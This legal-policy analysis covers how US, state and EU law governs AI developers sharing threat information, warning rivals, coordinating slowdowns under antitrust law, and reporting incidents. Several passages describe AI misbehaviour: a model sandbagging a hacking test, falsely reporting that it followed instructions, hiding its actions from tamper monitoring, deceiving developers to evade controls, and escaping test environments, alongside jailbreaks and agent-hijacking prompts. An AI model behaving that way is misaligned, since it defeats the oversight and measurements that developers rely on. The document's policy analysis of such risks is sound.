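Another recommendation is to subtly change the answers given to suspected distillers, so that models trained on those answers turn out worse. This is legally riskier than sharing a warning. If distillation is not a cybersecurity threat, the act does not authorize a defensive measure against it. Even if it is, the act's bar on lawsuits does not cover the use of defensive measures. A paying customer wrongly suspected of distillation could sue over getting worse answers.

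### Deception seen only in testing

Suppose a model deliberately scores badly on a test of its hacking skills, or reports to its testers that it followed an instruction it had ignored. No outsider has attacked anything, and the model has not harmed a system. The developer may still want to warn others, because similarly trained models may do the same.

The best argument for coverage is that the act also protects warnings about vulnerabilities nobody has exploited. If a model learns to hide its actions from software that monitors the company's servers for tampering, that tendency counts as a vulnerability because it could help defeat a security control. A model's tendency to lie about a test score usually doesn't count, because it defeats the developer's measurement without weakening a control on a computer system.

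Developers need the act's permission less for sharing test results than in the other cases, because test results normally contain no customers' messages and no general law forbids a company to publish its own research. Without the act's coverage, developers mainly lose its secondary protections, including its antitrust exemption and its limits on public disclosure and on how regulators can use the information.

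### A biological weapon and the user's conversation

Asking a chatbot how to make a pathogen spread more easily does not threaten an information system, so neither the text of the request nor the user's name is a cyber threat indicator, even though the user may pose a much greater danger than a phisher. If the user stole somebody's account to make the request, the act covers sharing the details of that theft, but not the rest of the conversation.

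A request for help with hacking would be treated differently. According to CNAS, the AI developer Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model for 80 to 90 percent of the work in an espionage campaign. The group targeted computer systems, so CISA 2015 could cover the methods and addresses the group used. This difference in treatment is odder because the act lets officials use a shared indicator to prevent an attack with a weapon of mass destruction, but its definition of an indicator excludes most warnings about such an attack.

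A developer that wants to report a would-be poisoner must therefore look to ordinary privacy law, especially the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which limits what public email providers and similar services may disclose. The Act's application to chatbots is unsettled.

A chatbot lets users send and receive electronic messages, which suggests that the statute applies. A developer might argue that it is the intended recipient of users' messages and can therefore consent to disclosing them. It might also point to a narrower rule for storage and processing services, which protects contents only if the provider has no authority to read them for purposes other than storage and processing. Conversations could fall outside that rule if the developer's terms let it train new models on them. Both arguments are reasonable, but a developer that loses can owe at least $1,000 in damages to each person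 whose messages it disclosed, so a cautious developer would assume that the statute applies.

On that assumption, the developer may not disclose the contents of a conversation unless an exception applies. A summary counts as contents too, because the statute protects the meaning of a message as well as its words. Four exceptions matter most:

- The user consents. A clear privacy policy might supply consent in advance, but courts may read vague wording narrowly.
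- The disclosure is necessary to protect the provider's own rights or property. This could help a developer that is fighting distillation of its model, but it does not clearly cover protecting a rival or the public.
- The provider came across the contents inadvertently and they appear to concern a crime. It may then give them to law enforcement. A developer that runs software to search for dangerous conversations would struggle to call its discovery inadvertent.
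- The provider believes in good faith that there is an emergency involving a danger of death or serious physical injury, and that it requires disclosure without delay. It may then give a government agency the communications relating to the emergency.

The emergency exception gives the provider considerable discretion. The provider does not have to be certain, and the potential victim can be anyone. If a user writes that a toxin is ready and names the station where it will be released, the developer can call the police at once and send them the relevant messages, but the exception does not require it to.

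At the other extreme, a student who asks how anthrax kills has not created an emergency. The hardest case is a user who spends months learning to culture a pathogen without naming a target or a date. The possible harm is enormous, but the developer may struggle to explain why disclosure could not wait for a warrant. Disclosure would be easier to justify if the user had already obtained the pathogen or was about to switch to a service that nobody monitors.

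The exception also covers only disclosures to American federal, state and local agencies, so a developer cannot use it to warn a rival that a banned user may try the rival's chatbot next. But the developer could give the rival the user's name, email address and IP address, because these are account records, not contents. The developer's privacy policy, its contracts or state law may still prevent this.

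CISA 2015 can override these restrictions, but only for information that qualifies as an indicator. If a conversation contains a prompt that hijacks an AI agent, the developer may share that prompt even though a user wrote it. But the developer must delete personal details unrelated to the attack, such as the same user's questions about a divorce.

### What AI companies already share

Rival developers have not waited for clearer law. All members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, have signed an agreement to share information about the risks of the most advanced AI, which the group announced on March 28, 2025, in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Sharing is voluntary, and the information must fall into one of three categories:

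- vulnerabilities and other flaws in AI models, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorized access to models or manipulate them
- "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act autonomously

The terms also restrict how recipients may use the information. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from the Forum, lists nine permitted uses, all related to safety or security. A company that learns of a jailbreak may use it to test its own model, repair a safeguard or create training data that closes a known safety gap, but not just to improve its product.

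*FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Forum's February 2026 progress update, reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, safety protocols and information about security vulnerabilities. They have also used the arrangement to develop tests and guidance for prompts that have both harmless and dangerous uses in biology or cybersecurity. The Forum says the exchange has led to concrete improvements at its members, but it has published too few details for outsiders to judge how large they are. It plans to let other AI developers join.

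CISA 2015 covers the three categories unevenly. Most information about threats and many of the flaws would qualify as indicators, but a finding that a new model can help a novice make a pathogen would not. The agreement can make members keep that finding confidential, but a private contract cannot stop a user, a shareholder or a regulator from taking legal action. For information that does qualify, the act reinforces the agreement because recipients must obey the sender's lawful restrictions to keep their own protection.

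Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported in April 2026 that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation. As the think tank CNAS has suggested, they could compare account details, network addresses, patterns of use and hashed prompts. Hashing turns each prompt into a fingerprint, so two developers can find out that they received the same text without showing it to each other.

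The exchange has been narrow. According to Just Security, Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told Congress that members had discussed how to identify distillation but, because of antitrust concerns, not how to counter it. In his prepared remarks, *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), he said companies needed clear guidance on what antitrust and export control law let them share, particularly about distillation. Export controls can matter because they may limit which technical details about a model a company can send to foreigners.

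### Should Congress add AI to the definitions?

Michael Daniel of the Cyber Threat Alliance told Roll Call that he could make "a good argument" that the existing definitions cover much of what AI companies need. He also said the act would "absolutely" benefit from terms for distillation and similar attacks. He wants Congress to renew the act unchanged for a few years and use that time to update it.

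Daniel and two co-authors made a more detailed case for reform in the CNAS article, arguing that doubt about which AI issues the act covers discourages companies from cooperating. They proposed protecting indicators of distillation, such as unusual patterns of questions, abuse of a model's API, and signs that many accounts are working together.

CISA 2015 covers stolen weights and intrusions by AI agents, but no reasonable reading of "cybersecurity threat" would include biological weapons or most deceptive behavior. Just Security's article says that the act does not cover the current risks from AI, and Senator Schiff's office (2026) says that AI threat-sharing has no equivalent protection. Both statements are too broad, and both come from supporters of a bill that they helped to write or shape.

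The main argument against widening the act is that it overrides privacy law. The privacy groups that opposed it in 2015 worried about stray personal details in technical data, but a chatbot conversation may consist almost entirely of personal details, including the user's illnesses, debts and fears. If Congress made signs of dangerous intent an indicator, a developer could send such a conversation to the government without a warrant, an emergency or the user's consent. The Department of Homeland Security might then pass it to the FBI and the NSA.

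The duty to remove personal information would do little to prevent this, because it applies only to details unrelated to the threat. When the supposed threat is a person's intentions, that person's name and words are directly related to it. An innocent novelist who had asked a chatbot about poisons might never learn that the government had the conversation.

Daniel and his co-authors say that ten years of practice have done much to settle the old privacy concerns. But the system that the inspectors general reviewed carried mostly addresses and file fingerprints, so its record is weak evidence of what would happen if companies started sending conversations.

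This is a strong objection to adding users' intentions to the act, but a weak one to adding technical facts about distillation. Congress could protect the sharing of network addresses, patterns of use and hashed prompts without letting developers disclose readable conversations, which would address most of Daniel's concern. Reports about dangerous users could stay under the Stored Communications Act, and Congress could clarify that law's emergency exception if it proved too narrow.

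Andrew Garbarino's bill to renew CISA 2015 would make a smaller change. As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Widespread Information Management for the Welfare of Infrastructure and Government Act* (2025) would add vulnerabilities affecting AI to the definition of an indicator. This would strengthen the case for sharing jailbreaks, but a flaw would still have to weaken a security control to qualify. The bill would also confirm that companies may use AI tools to share indicators and remove personal information. It would keep the terms-of-service exclusion, so it would not settle the status of distillation, and it would not address biological weapons. A September 2025 amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2025) would also let the government give one-time access to classified information to selected people at companies that own or operate AI.

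A bill from Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks has much broader AI terms. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) lists as introduced on July 23, would cover risks that include:

- theft or distillation of AI by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or by an entity that one of them owns, controls or directs, if it significantly threatens national security
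- AI that substantially helps someone develop or use a biological, chemical, nuclear, radiological or offensive cyber weapon
- AI that substantially weakens people's ability to oversee or shut it down, including through deception
- unauthorized access to AI that creates a substantial risk of such consequences

These terms could cover all six incidents in the table, though each has limits. For example, the three security agencies say only that the Chinese government was probably aware of the distillation campaigns, not that it controlled them. A developer might instead have to show that the copying created a substantial risk of another listed harm, such as cyberattacks using the copied model. Deception in a test would count only if it indicated a substantial loss of oversight.

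The bill's terms can be broad because it offers mainly an antitrust exemption. It would not override the Stored Communications Act or bar a user from suing over a disclosed conversation. Developers could discuss the danger a model poses but would gain no new right to reveal what its users wrote.

Two other proposals would give new tasks to NIST, the federal standards agency. A bipartisan bill would have NIST develop guidance on distillation attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* would have NIST support voluntary reporting and tracking of AI flaws, consulting the cybersecurity agency. Guidance could help companies recognize a distillation campaign, but it could not protect them from lawsuits over sharing information about it with one another.

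## Do rival AI developers need an antitrust exemption to share safety information?

Rival AI developers probably do not need a new antitrust exemption to warn one another about attacks and failures. They have more reason to want one before agreeing to hold back a model, because such an agreement limits what customers can buy. Agreements on common safety tests fall in between. People debating the issue in 2026 often treated the three as one question, partly because a Senate bill introduced in July would exempt both warnings and agreements to delay models.

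### Warnings, common tests and delays

Suppose three companies make most of the leading AI models. One of them finds that a short prompt makes its unreleased model break into hospital networks, and suspects its rivals' models would do the same.

The company could send its rivals the prompt and a filter that blocks it. This carries little antitrust risk, because nobody can use the prompt to set prices. The prompt helps people attack computers, so it should count as a cyber threat indicator, and the antitrust exemption in CISA 2015 should cover the exchange. The exemption would not apply if the prompt produced instructions for growing a biological virus. A court would then use the rule of reason, and a plaintiff would still struggle to show harm to competition.

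However, a warning about AI can be more commercially sensitive than one about a malicious internet address. A company that describes what its unreleased model can do also reveals how far its research has advanced. Its rivals may hurry their own launches, or relax if they learn they are ahead. The company can reduce this risk by leaving out the model's test scores and launch date.

The three companies could also agree on a common test of whether a model can break into hospital networks. Such tests can help buyers compare products, and courts normally judge them under the rule of reason. But large companies could design a test that smaller competitors cannot afford, or one that fails a rival's design for no good reason. The antitrust exemption in CISA 2015 covers assistance in preventing a cybersecurity threat, so one company's engineers could probably help another check its model. It would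 not cover a promise by all three never to sell a model that failed. If they also persuaded cloud companies not to host a competitor's model, they could face a boycott claim, which the exemption expressly does not bar.

An agreement to wait three months before releasing any new model would be the riskiest. Customers would have to use older models, and none of the three companies would fear losing them to a rival's new one. When competitors agree to restrict output, courts usually condemn the agreement without examining its effects, unless the restriction is a reasonable part of a larger joint project. The 2015 exemption does not cover limits on output, except perhaps where companies coordinate the date of a security fix.

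### Why safety may not count as a defense

If customers sued over the delay, the companies would want to argue that it had protected hospitals. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to consider a safety argument for a ban on price bidding. That suggests the judge might not weigh the companies' argument at all. The court reasoned that the Sherman Act rests on the assumption that competition improves every part of a bargain, including safety, and that an exception for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the statute. In 1986 the court also rejected the defense of a group of Indiana dentists who had agreed to withhold X-rays from insurers, supposedly to protect the quality of care.

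AI developers could try to argue that safety benefits competition. Customers do not want a model that damages their systems, so a delay that lets the companies repair the model arguably gives customers a better product. A plaintiff could reply that customers who care about safety can choose the safer model themselves if they know which one it is.

That reply is much less convincing when a model endangers people who are not its customers. A hospital has no say in which chatbot its attackers buy, so competition for customers does little to protect it. The danger to such third parties is the best reason for delaying a dangerous model, but under *Professional Engineers* a court may disregard it.

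Some antitrust experts think the law should continue to reject safety as a justification for reducing competition. One respondent to the November survey by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned that accepting this justification "could open the door to considering myriad other such factors". The respondent also thought the antitrust agencies lacked the expertise to weigh lost competition against safety.

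Warnings mostly avoid the problem. A company that shares a malicious prompt has not reduced competition, so it has nothing to justify.

### What the Banks–Schiff bill would exempt

On July 23, 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides introduced it in the House. Besides the risks described earlier, such as distillation by hostile countries, the bill covers both serious disruption of critical infrastructure and AI self-improvement that creates a substantial risk of one of the other harms.

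The U.S. Senate text sets these conditions:

- Companies may exchange information or assistance about a covered risk if they act in good faith and exclusively for security. Other purposes may account for no more than "an insubstantial part" of what they do.
- Companies may agree to delay or limit the development, testing, release or use of AI to reduce a covered risk. They must first send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice of the risk and the proposed restriction.
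- A company that receives information or help must use it for security and have reasonable internal controls against other uses.
- A company that relies on the exemption in court must prove its good faith and exclusive purpose.
- The Attorney General can ask a court to stop the conduct if the companies cannot prove this. A court can also stop it if it is likely to increase the covered risks overall, as a delay might if it let a Chinese competitor overtake them.

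*Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026) describes the bill as tracking CISA 2015. That is fair for the bill's terms on information, but CISA 2015 contains nothing like the bill's permission to agree on delays.

Companies that want to delay a release would need to give notice but would not need approval. The bill sets no waiting period and no maximum length for a delay. It also exempts the notice from public-records requests, so customers and smaller competitors might not learn that an agreement existed. Those provisions would let companies respond quickly to a sudden danger but would also make abuse harder to detect.

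The bill also has fewer express exclusions than CISA 2015. Its protection for information sharing does not cover price-fixing, boycotts or exchanges of price and cost information. But it drops CISA 2015's exclusions for customer lists and future competitive planning, and it does not apply the remaining exclusions to agreed delays. Part of this is practical, because companies cannot arrange a delay without discussing their release plans. The bill's exclusive-purpose requirement would have to prevent most of the abuse.

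That requirement could be hard to meet. A company ahead of its rivals benefits commercially if everybody stops, and one short of computing power may welcome the pause. A plaintiff would look for emails in which executives mentioned these advantages. Because the companies would carry the burden of proof, a judge would often have to examine such evidence before dismissing the suit. The exemption would therefore give the companies a good chance of winning, but they might still face an expensive case.

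The bill does not mention shared tests by name, but its definition of a security purpose includes "evaluating" and "testing" a risk, so companies could probably develop a test together as an exchange of information. If they agreed to withhold every model that failed, that would limit releases, and they would need to notify the Justice Department. John Connell, a Google executive, praised the bill partly because it would help companies collaborate on standards and benchmarks.

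Google was the only leading AI developer among the 14 endorsers that Schiff's office named. The others included AI safety groups, conservative policy organizations, software trade associations and the health industry's information sharing center.

### Where the bill stands

The bill has not become law. The Senate and House versions went to their chambers' Judiciary Committees, according to PolicySoup's bill-tracking entries *S. 5105 (119th) Legislative Design* and *H.R. 9914 (119th) Legislative Design*.

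Its sponsors also tried to attach it to the annual defense bill. Schiff and Banks submitted it as amendment 6561 to the Senate's version. The Congressional Record shows that it was "ordered to lie on the table", which means that senators could still call it up later. Latta submitted an amendment with similar definitions to the House Rules Committee, which decides which amendments members may vote on.

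Press accounts suggest that the senators got further than this. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that they had secured a narrow exemption in the defense legislation earlier in the year. According to *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (Claims Journal, 2026), a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the proposal was now part of a defense bill. Senators often agree on a package of amendments before a vote, which could explain why the public record shows only a submission.

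It remains unclear whether the final defense bill will include the AI exemption. The Senate's bill failed a procedural vote in July. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the version passed by the full House with the Senate Armed Services Committee's version.

### From an essay to a lawsuit

The debate became much more public in September, when the subject changed from sharing threat information to slowing AI development. In July, senior employees at several leading developers had signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work and calling on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

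On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging developers to restrain work on the most advanced systems so that researchers could better understand the dangers. He recognized the antitrust problem and wrote that it would help if the US government mediated discussions between developers "or at least" enabled them, though officials would not have to take part. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals the same day.

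Three days later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the company had been talking with Anthropic and Google about safety for several weeks. He said OpenAI saw no need for an antitrust waiver and compared the talks to safety cooperation between airlines. Anthropic and Google did not immediately comment.

OpenAI and Anthropic may have been describing different things. If the three companies were exchanging test results and safeguards, OpenAI was probably right that existing law allows it. Amodei's proposal to coordinate a slower pace is much harder to fit within existing law. The airline comparison supports sharing safety information but not coordinating a slowdown, because airlines share accident data without agreeing to fly fewer planes.

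On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reported that the plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They allege that the companies agreed, largely through the essay and the replies of September 12, to slow down, and that this would make subscriptions less valuable. They accept that each company may slow down by itself but object to the companies doing so together, which they call a "shortcut" around individual accountability.

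The plaintiffs must prove an agreement, and public praise for an essay is weak evidence of one, because an executive can think that everyone should slow down without promising to do it. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, a 2007 Supreme Court decision, an antitrust complaint must contain facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, and parallel behavior alone is not enough. The companies may also jointly ask the government for new laws or an exemption, because the Court has long held that antitrust law does not punish lobbying.

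Lehane's remarks could help the plaintiffs more than the essay does. They show that at least three of the four companies were in private contact before September 12, but not whether the companies agreed on anything. If the judge lets the case proceed, the plaintiffs can demand records of those talks.

TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026) describes the suit as a proposed class action, meaning a court has not yet approved the group the plaintiffs want to represent. A case less than three months old is normally still at the stage where defendants ask the judge to dismiss it.

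The suit shows that private plaintiffs will act quickly on any sign of a coordinated slowdown. The plaintiffs are not complaining about developers warning one another of jailbreaks or stolen weights, so the suit does not show that developers face litigation for doing so.

### How the administration responded

The Trump administration has been friendlier to cooperation against distillation than to a coordinated slowdown. In April it promised to help companies coordinate against distillation. That month Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, said the department wanted to ensure that companies "aren't running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

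FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson responded to the calls for an exemption on September 15, saying "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving a personal opinion, did not name Anthropic, and noted that the president would set AI policy.

The administration's criticism later became sharper. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. In business slang, a "moat" is something that keeps competitors out. New safety rules may cost a start-up proportionately more than a large developer, and an exemption could let the large developers compete less hard with one another. A company that obtained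 both the rules and the exemption could become very difficult to challenge.

This suspicion is reasonable for a broad exemption for pacing, but less persuasive against exchanging malicious prompts. Small developers would benefit from that exchange too if they could join, as the Frontier Model Forum plans to allow.

### The case for a narrow exemption

Schnabel and Crane, who helped shape the Banks–Schiff bill through their Law Reform Institute, made a detailed case for it in Just Security. Their first concern is speed. A researcher who finds a flaw in several companies' models may need to call a counterpart at a rival that afternoon. Antitrust analysis depends so much on the facts of each case that a company's lawyers cannot give researchers general permission for such calls, and busy researchers may not bother to ask. Start-ups have even less money for legal reviews.

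They also argue that some precautions work only if every leading developer takes them. If one company limits its newest model to trusted partners so that Chinese developers cannot distill it, but a rival sells an equally capable model to anybody, the Chinese developers can distill the rival's model instead. The first company then loses customers and protects very little. The same problem arises when the government wants more time to examine new models. A recent executive order asks for a voluntary 30-day review before release, and a company that offered 90 days on its own would give its rivals a two-month advantage.

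Schnabel and Crane use two measurements to describe the danger of delay. Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's director, testified that American models' lead over foreign ones had shrunk from between 12 and 18 months to between four and six, partly because of distillation. The UK's AI Security Institute found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, were six to ten months behind closed ones in hacking skills in 2025 and four to seven months behind by mid-2026. These measurements suggest that developers have less time to prepare defenses, but they don't show how much of the lead an antitrust exemption would restore.

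Their evidence that antitrust law is what holds companies back is the weakest part of their case. They rely largely on developers' public statements and employees' remarks at private events, and they acknowledge that competition and personal rivalries also discourage cooperation. A company that does not want to help a rival can easily use antitrust law as an excuse. Meserole's testimony that the forum's members had avoided discussing how to counter distillation is better evidence because it concerns a specific discussion that did not take place.

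Schnabel and Crane argue more convincingly that guidance from the antitrust agencies would not be enough, since it does not stop private suits. The subscribers sued six days after Amodei's essay. The exemption in CISA 2015 came 20 months after the agencies' 2014 statement on cyber threats. Schnabel and Crane think AI is developing too fast for Congress to wait that long again.

### The case against an exemption

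Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the large AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". They favor structuring safety talks differently until Washington provides what they regard as real leadership. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, took a similar view of a "constitution" that AI leaders had signed to police themselves. "Self-regulation efforts by big tech have been a proven failure," she said, and she called on Congress to help regulate AI (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026).

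The main worry is that a safety agreement can serve its members' commercial interests. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members to keep plastic conduit out of an influential building code. They said that burning plastic could give off toxic fumes. The Supreme Court held that they were not immune from antitrust law. AI developers could do something similar with a safety test that favored their own models, and few outsiders would have the expertise or access to object.

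In the chamber's November survey, one expert who opposed an exemption pointed to a "long history" of industries setting anticompetitive standards under the pretext of safety. Another opponent feared that Congress would write rules that technology would soon make obsolete, and noted that agencies can amend or withdraw guidance more easily. A third wanted the government to regulate AI before harm occurs, arguing that major developers had shown they would not put safety first. One respondent, however, supported an exemption or guidance for explicit coordination.

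The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's survey is useful but incomplete evidence of expert opinion. The Chamber asked what antitrust law should do if companies agree to slow or coordinate the rollout of new capabilities, but did not ask about warnings. An expert who opposes an exemption for delays might accept one for technical information, as Congress did in 2015. The Chamber also put an exemption and guidance in the same answer option, although many respondents wanted only guidance.

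Congress could pass the Banks–Schiff bill's terms on exchanging information without those on delays. This would answer most of the objections about cartels and give researchers the quick permission that Schnabel and Crane want. It would not help a developer that is afraid to be the only one holding back a dangerous model.

### What companies could use instead

*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, by Miller, argues that developers have more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests. The existing options differ greatly in how much they protect developers from private suits.

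| Option | What it suits best | Effect on a private antitrust suit |
|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | A planned program of exchanges | No protection, though a judge may find the letter persuasive |
| Standard-setting body | Common tests | The members can still owe triple damages |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Joint research and testing | The rule of reason applies, and damages are limited to the actual loss if the companies give notice |
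| Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | Cooperation that the government sponsors for national defense | A defense, if the companies follow the agreement |
| Banks–Schiff bill, if enacted | Warnings, joint testing and delays | A defense, if the companies prove their purpose |

Schnabel and Crane object that a business review letter often takes months to get, which is too slow for an urgent warning. But companies could request a letter in advance for a standing program, describing what researchers may tell one another and what they must leave out. Once they had the letter, they could send each warning within minutes. A delay in releasing a model would be harder to plan for, because its length and its effect on competition depend on the danger that prompts it.

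A standard-setting body can reduce the risk of a suit by letting small developers, customers and independent researchers take part and by publishing the reasons for its decisions. One of the chamber's experts thought such a body might be able to handle AI safety under existing law. If a qualifying body notifies the antitrust agencies of its work, a plaintiff can recover only actual damages from it. But this limit does not cover the companies that participate. Those companies face less legal risk if they use a test to inform customers than if they agree to ban whatever fails it.

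The National Cooperative Research and Production Act is the most useful of these laws for joint testing. Congress passed it in 1984 to encourage competitors to do research together and extended it to joint production in 1993. Courts must judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason. If its members notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing their agreement, a plaintiff who wins an antitrust suit against them recovers its actual loss instead of three times that amount. The agencies publish a notice of the venture, so competitors and customers can learn about it.

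Schnabel and Crane say this procedure will generally be unavailable because AI researchers often need to cooperate without a formal contract. Their objection is good when two researchers need to speak the same day, but weaker for a permanent program to test models for hacking skills, which would need a written agreement anyway. The act would not protect an agreement to slow down, because it generally excludes agreements that restrict how members market their own products. The Mercatus Center, a research center that commented on the agencies' planned guidelines, wants the agencies to presume that genuine AI research ventures benefit competition if they are reasonably limited to work such as research and testing. This presumption would make government challenges less likely but would not bind private plaintiffs.

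Government supervision protects companies from antitrust liability only if a statute provides that protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies accused of propping up gasoline prices argued that federal officials had known of their program and approved it. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity, because Congress had not authorized the officials to grant any. Developers would have the same problem if they met at a federal AI testing center or relied on an encouraging statement from the White House.

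Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 does provide for antitrust immunity. It lets the president or a delegated official arrange a voluntary agreement between companies to deal with a threat to national defense. The Attorney General, after consulting the FTC's chair, must find that a less anticompetitive arrangement could not reasonably achieve the same purpose. Companies that follow the agreement have a defense to antitrust suits, including private ones. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to coordinate supplies of protective equipment and other medical goods during the COVID-19 pandemic.

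An agreement against distillation by Chinese developers might fit section 708 well, and one to prevent AI from helping with weapons might also qualify. Either agreement would take longer to set up than a phone call, and the companies would have to let officials oversee their discussions. It would also need support from an administration whose FTC chairman has told people to be suspicious of requests for antitrust exemptions.

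## What protections would AI developers need before telling governments?

AI developers already have to report some incidents to governments. California has required this since January 2026, the European Union has its own rules, and New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027. These laws keep most reports from the public, but none stops a government from using a report against the company that sent it. A developer that volunteers more than the law requires takes the same risk.

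### What developers must already report

California's SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose AI model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must report any "critical safety incident", which means one of the following:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
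- harm from a "catastrophic risk", such as a model's help with a biological weapon or an unsupervised cyberattack, where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's deception of its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it

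According to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, which has a confidential portal that the public can also use. If someone is at imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

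California exempts the reports from its public-records law, but the office and the state's attorney general may share them with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government. Before sharing a report, they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. The law does not limit how recipients may use a report against the developer, and it preserves victims' existing rights to sue. If a developer and its affiliates earn more than $500 million a year, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million from the developer for failing to report. Smaller developers have the same duty, but the law sets no penalty for them.

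New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), used California's four triggers. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) sets a much shorter deadline than California's, requiring a developer to report within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that an incident has occurred. The report goes to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which must consider forwarding it to the attorney general, who can sue the developer for breaking the act. Reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, even after the office passes them to another government body.

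A developer reporting within 72 hours may still be guessing at the cause, and a wrong guess could hurt it in court. Both states let it amend the report later. Their bans on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also exempt statements made reasonably and in good faith.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The details are in a code of practice, which CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes as a voluntary tool for complying with the act. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code, a developer has two days to report a model's role in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Makers of AI systems that the act classes as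 high-risk have a separate reporting duty, with deadlines of two to 15 days, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

The EU code also requires much more information than California does. California's form requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. The EU code requires the chain of events and eventually an analysis of the root cause, including the inputs that led to the model's behavior and any safeguards that failed. The AI Office must treat this information as confidential under Article 78 of the AI Act.

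According to the code's introduction, reporting "is not an admission of wrongdoing". This helps a developer argue that filing a report proves nothing, but it does not stop the Commission from using the report's contents to investigate. In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the law firm act legal doubts whether even this limited principle will hold in practice.

### What Congress has proposed

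The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require AI developers nationwide to report incidents within 72 hours to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. Developers would have to report stolen weights or loss of control even if no one was killed or injured, which the states do not require. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, interprets the bill as requiring developers to report any model's escape from its test environment.

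Under the bill, only officials who need to know about a report could see it, but state attorneys general could opt in to receive copies. The reporting section contains no express exemption from FOIA and no limit on using a report against its sender. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) mentions neither protection in any section of the bill. It does say that the secretary of commerce, whose department would receive the reports, could suspend work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

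The bill would also prevent states from imposing their own incident-reporting duties on developers. Critics objected to an earlier draft because it would override state laws, which Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation called a "generational mistake", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). That draft would also have renewed CISA 2015 through fiscal 2035.

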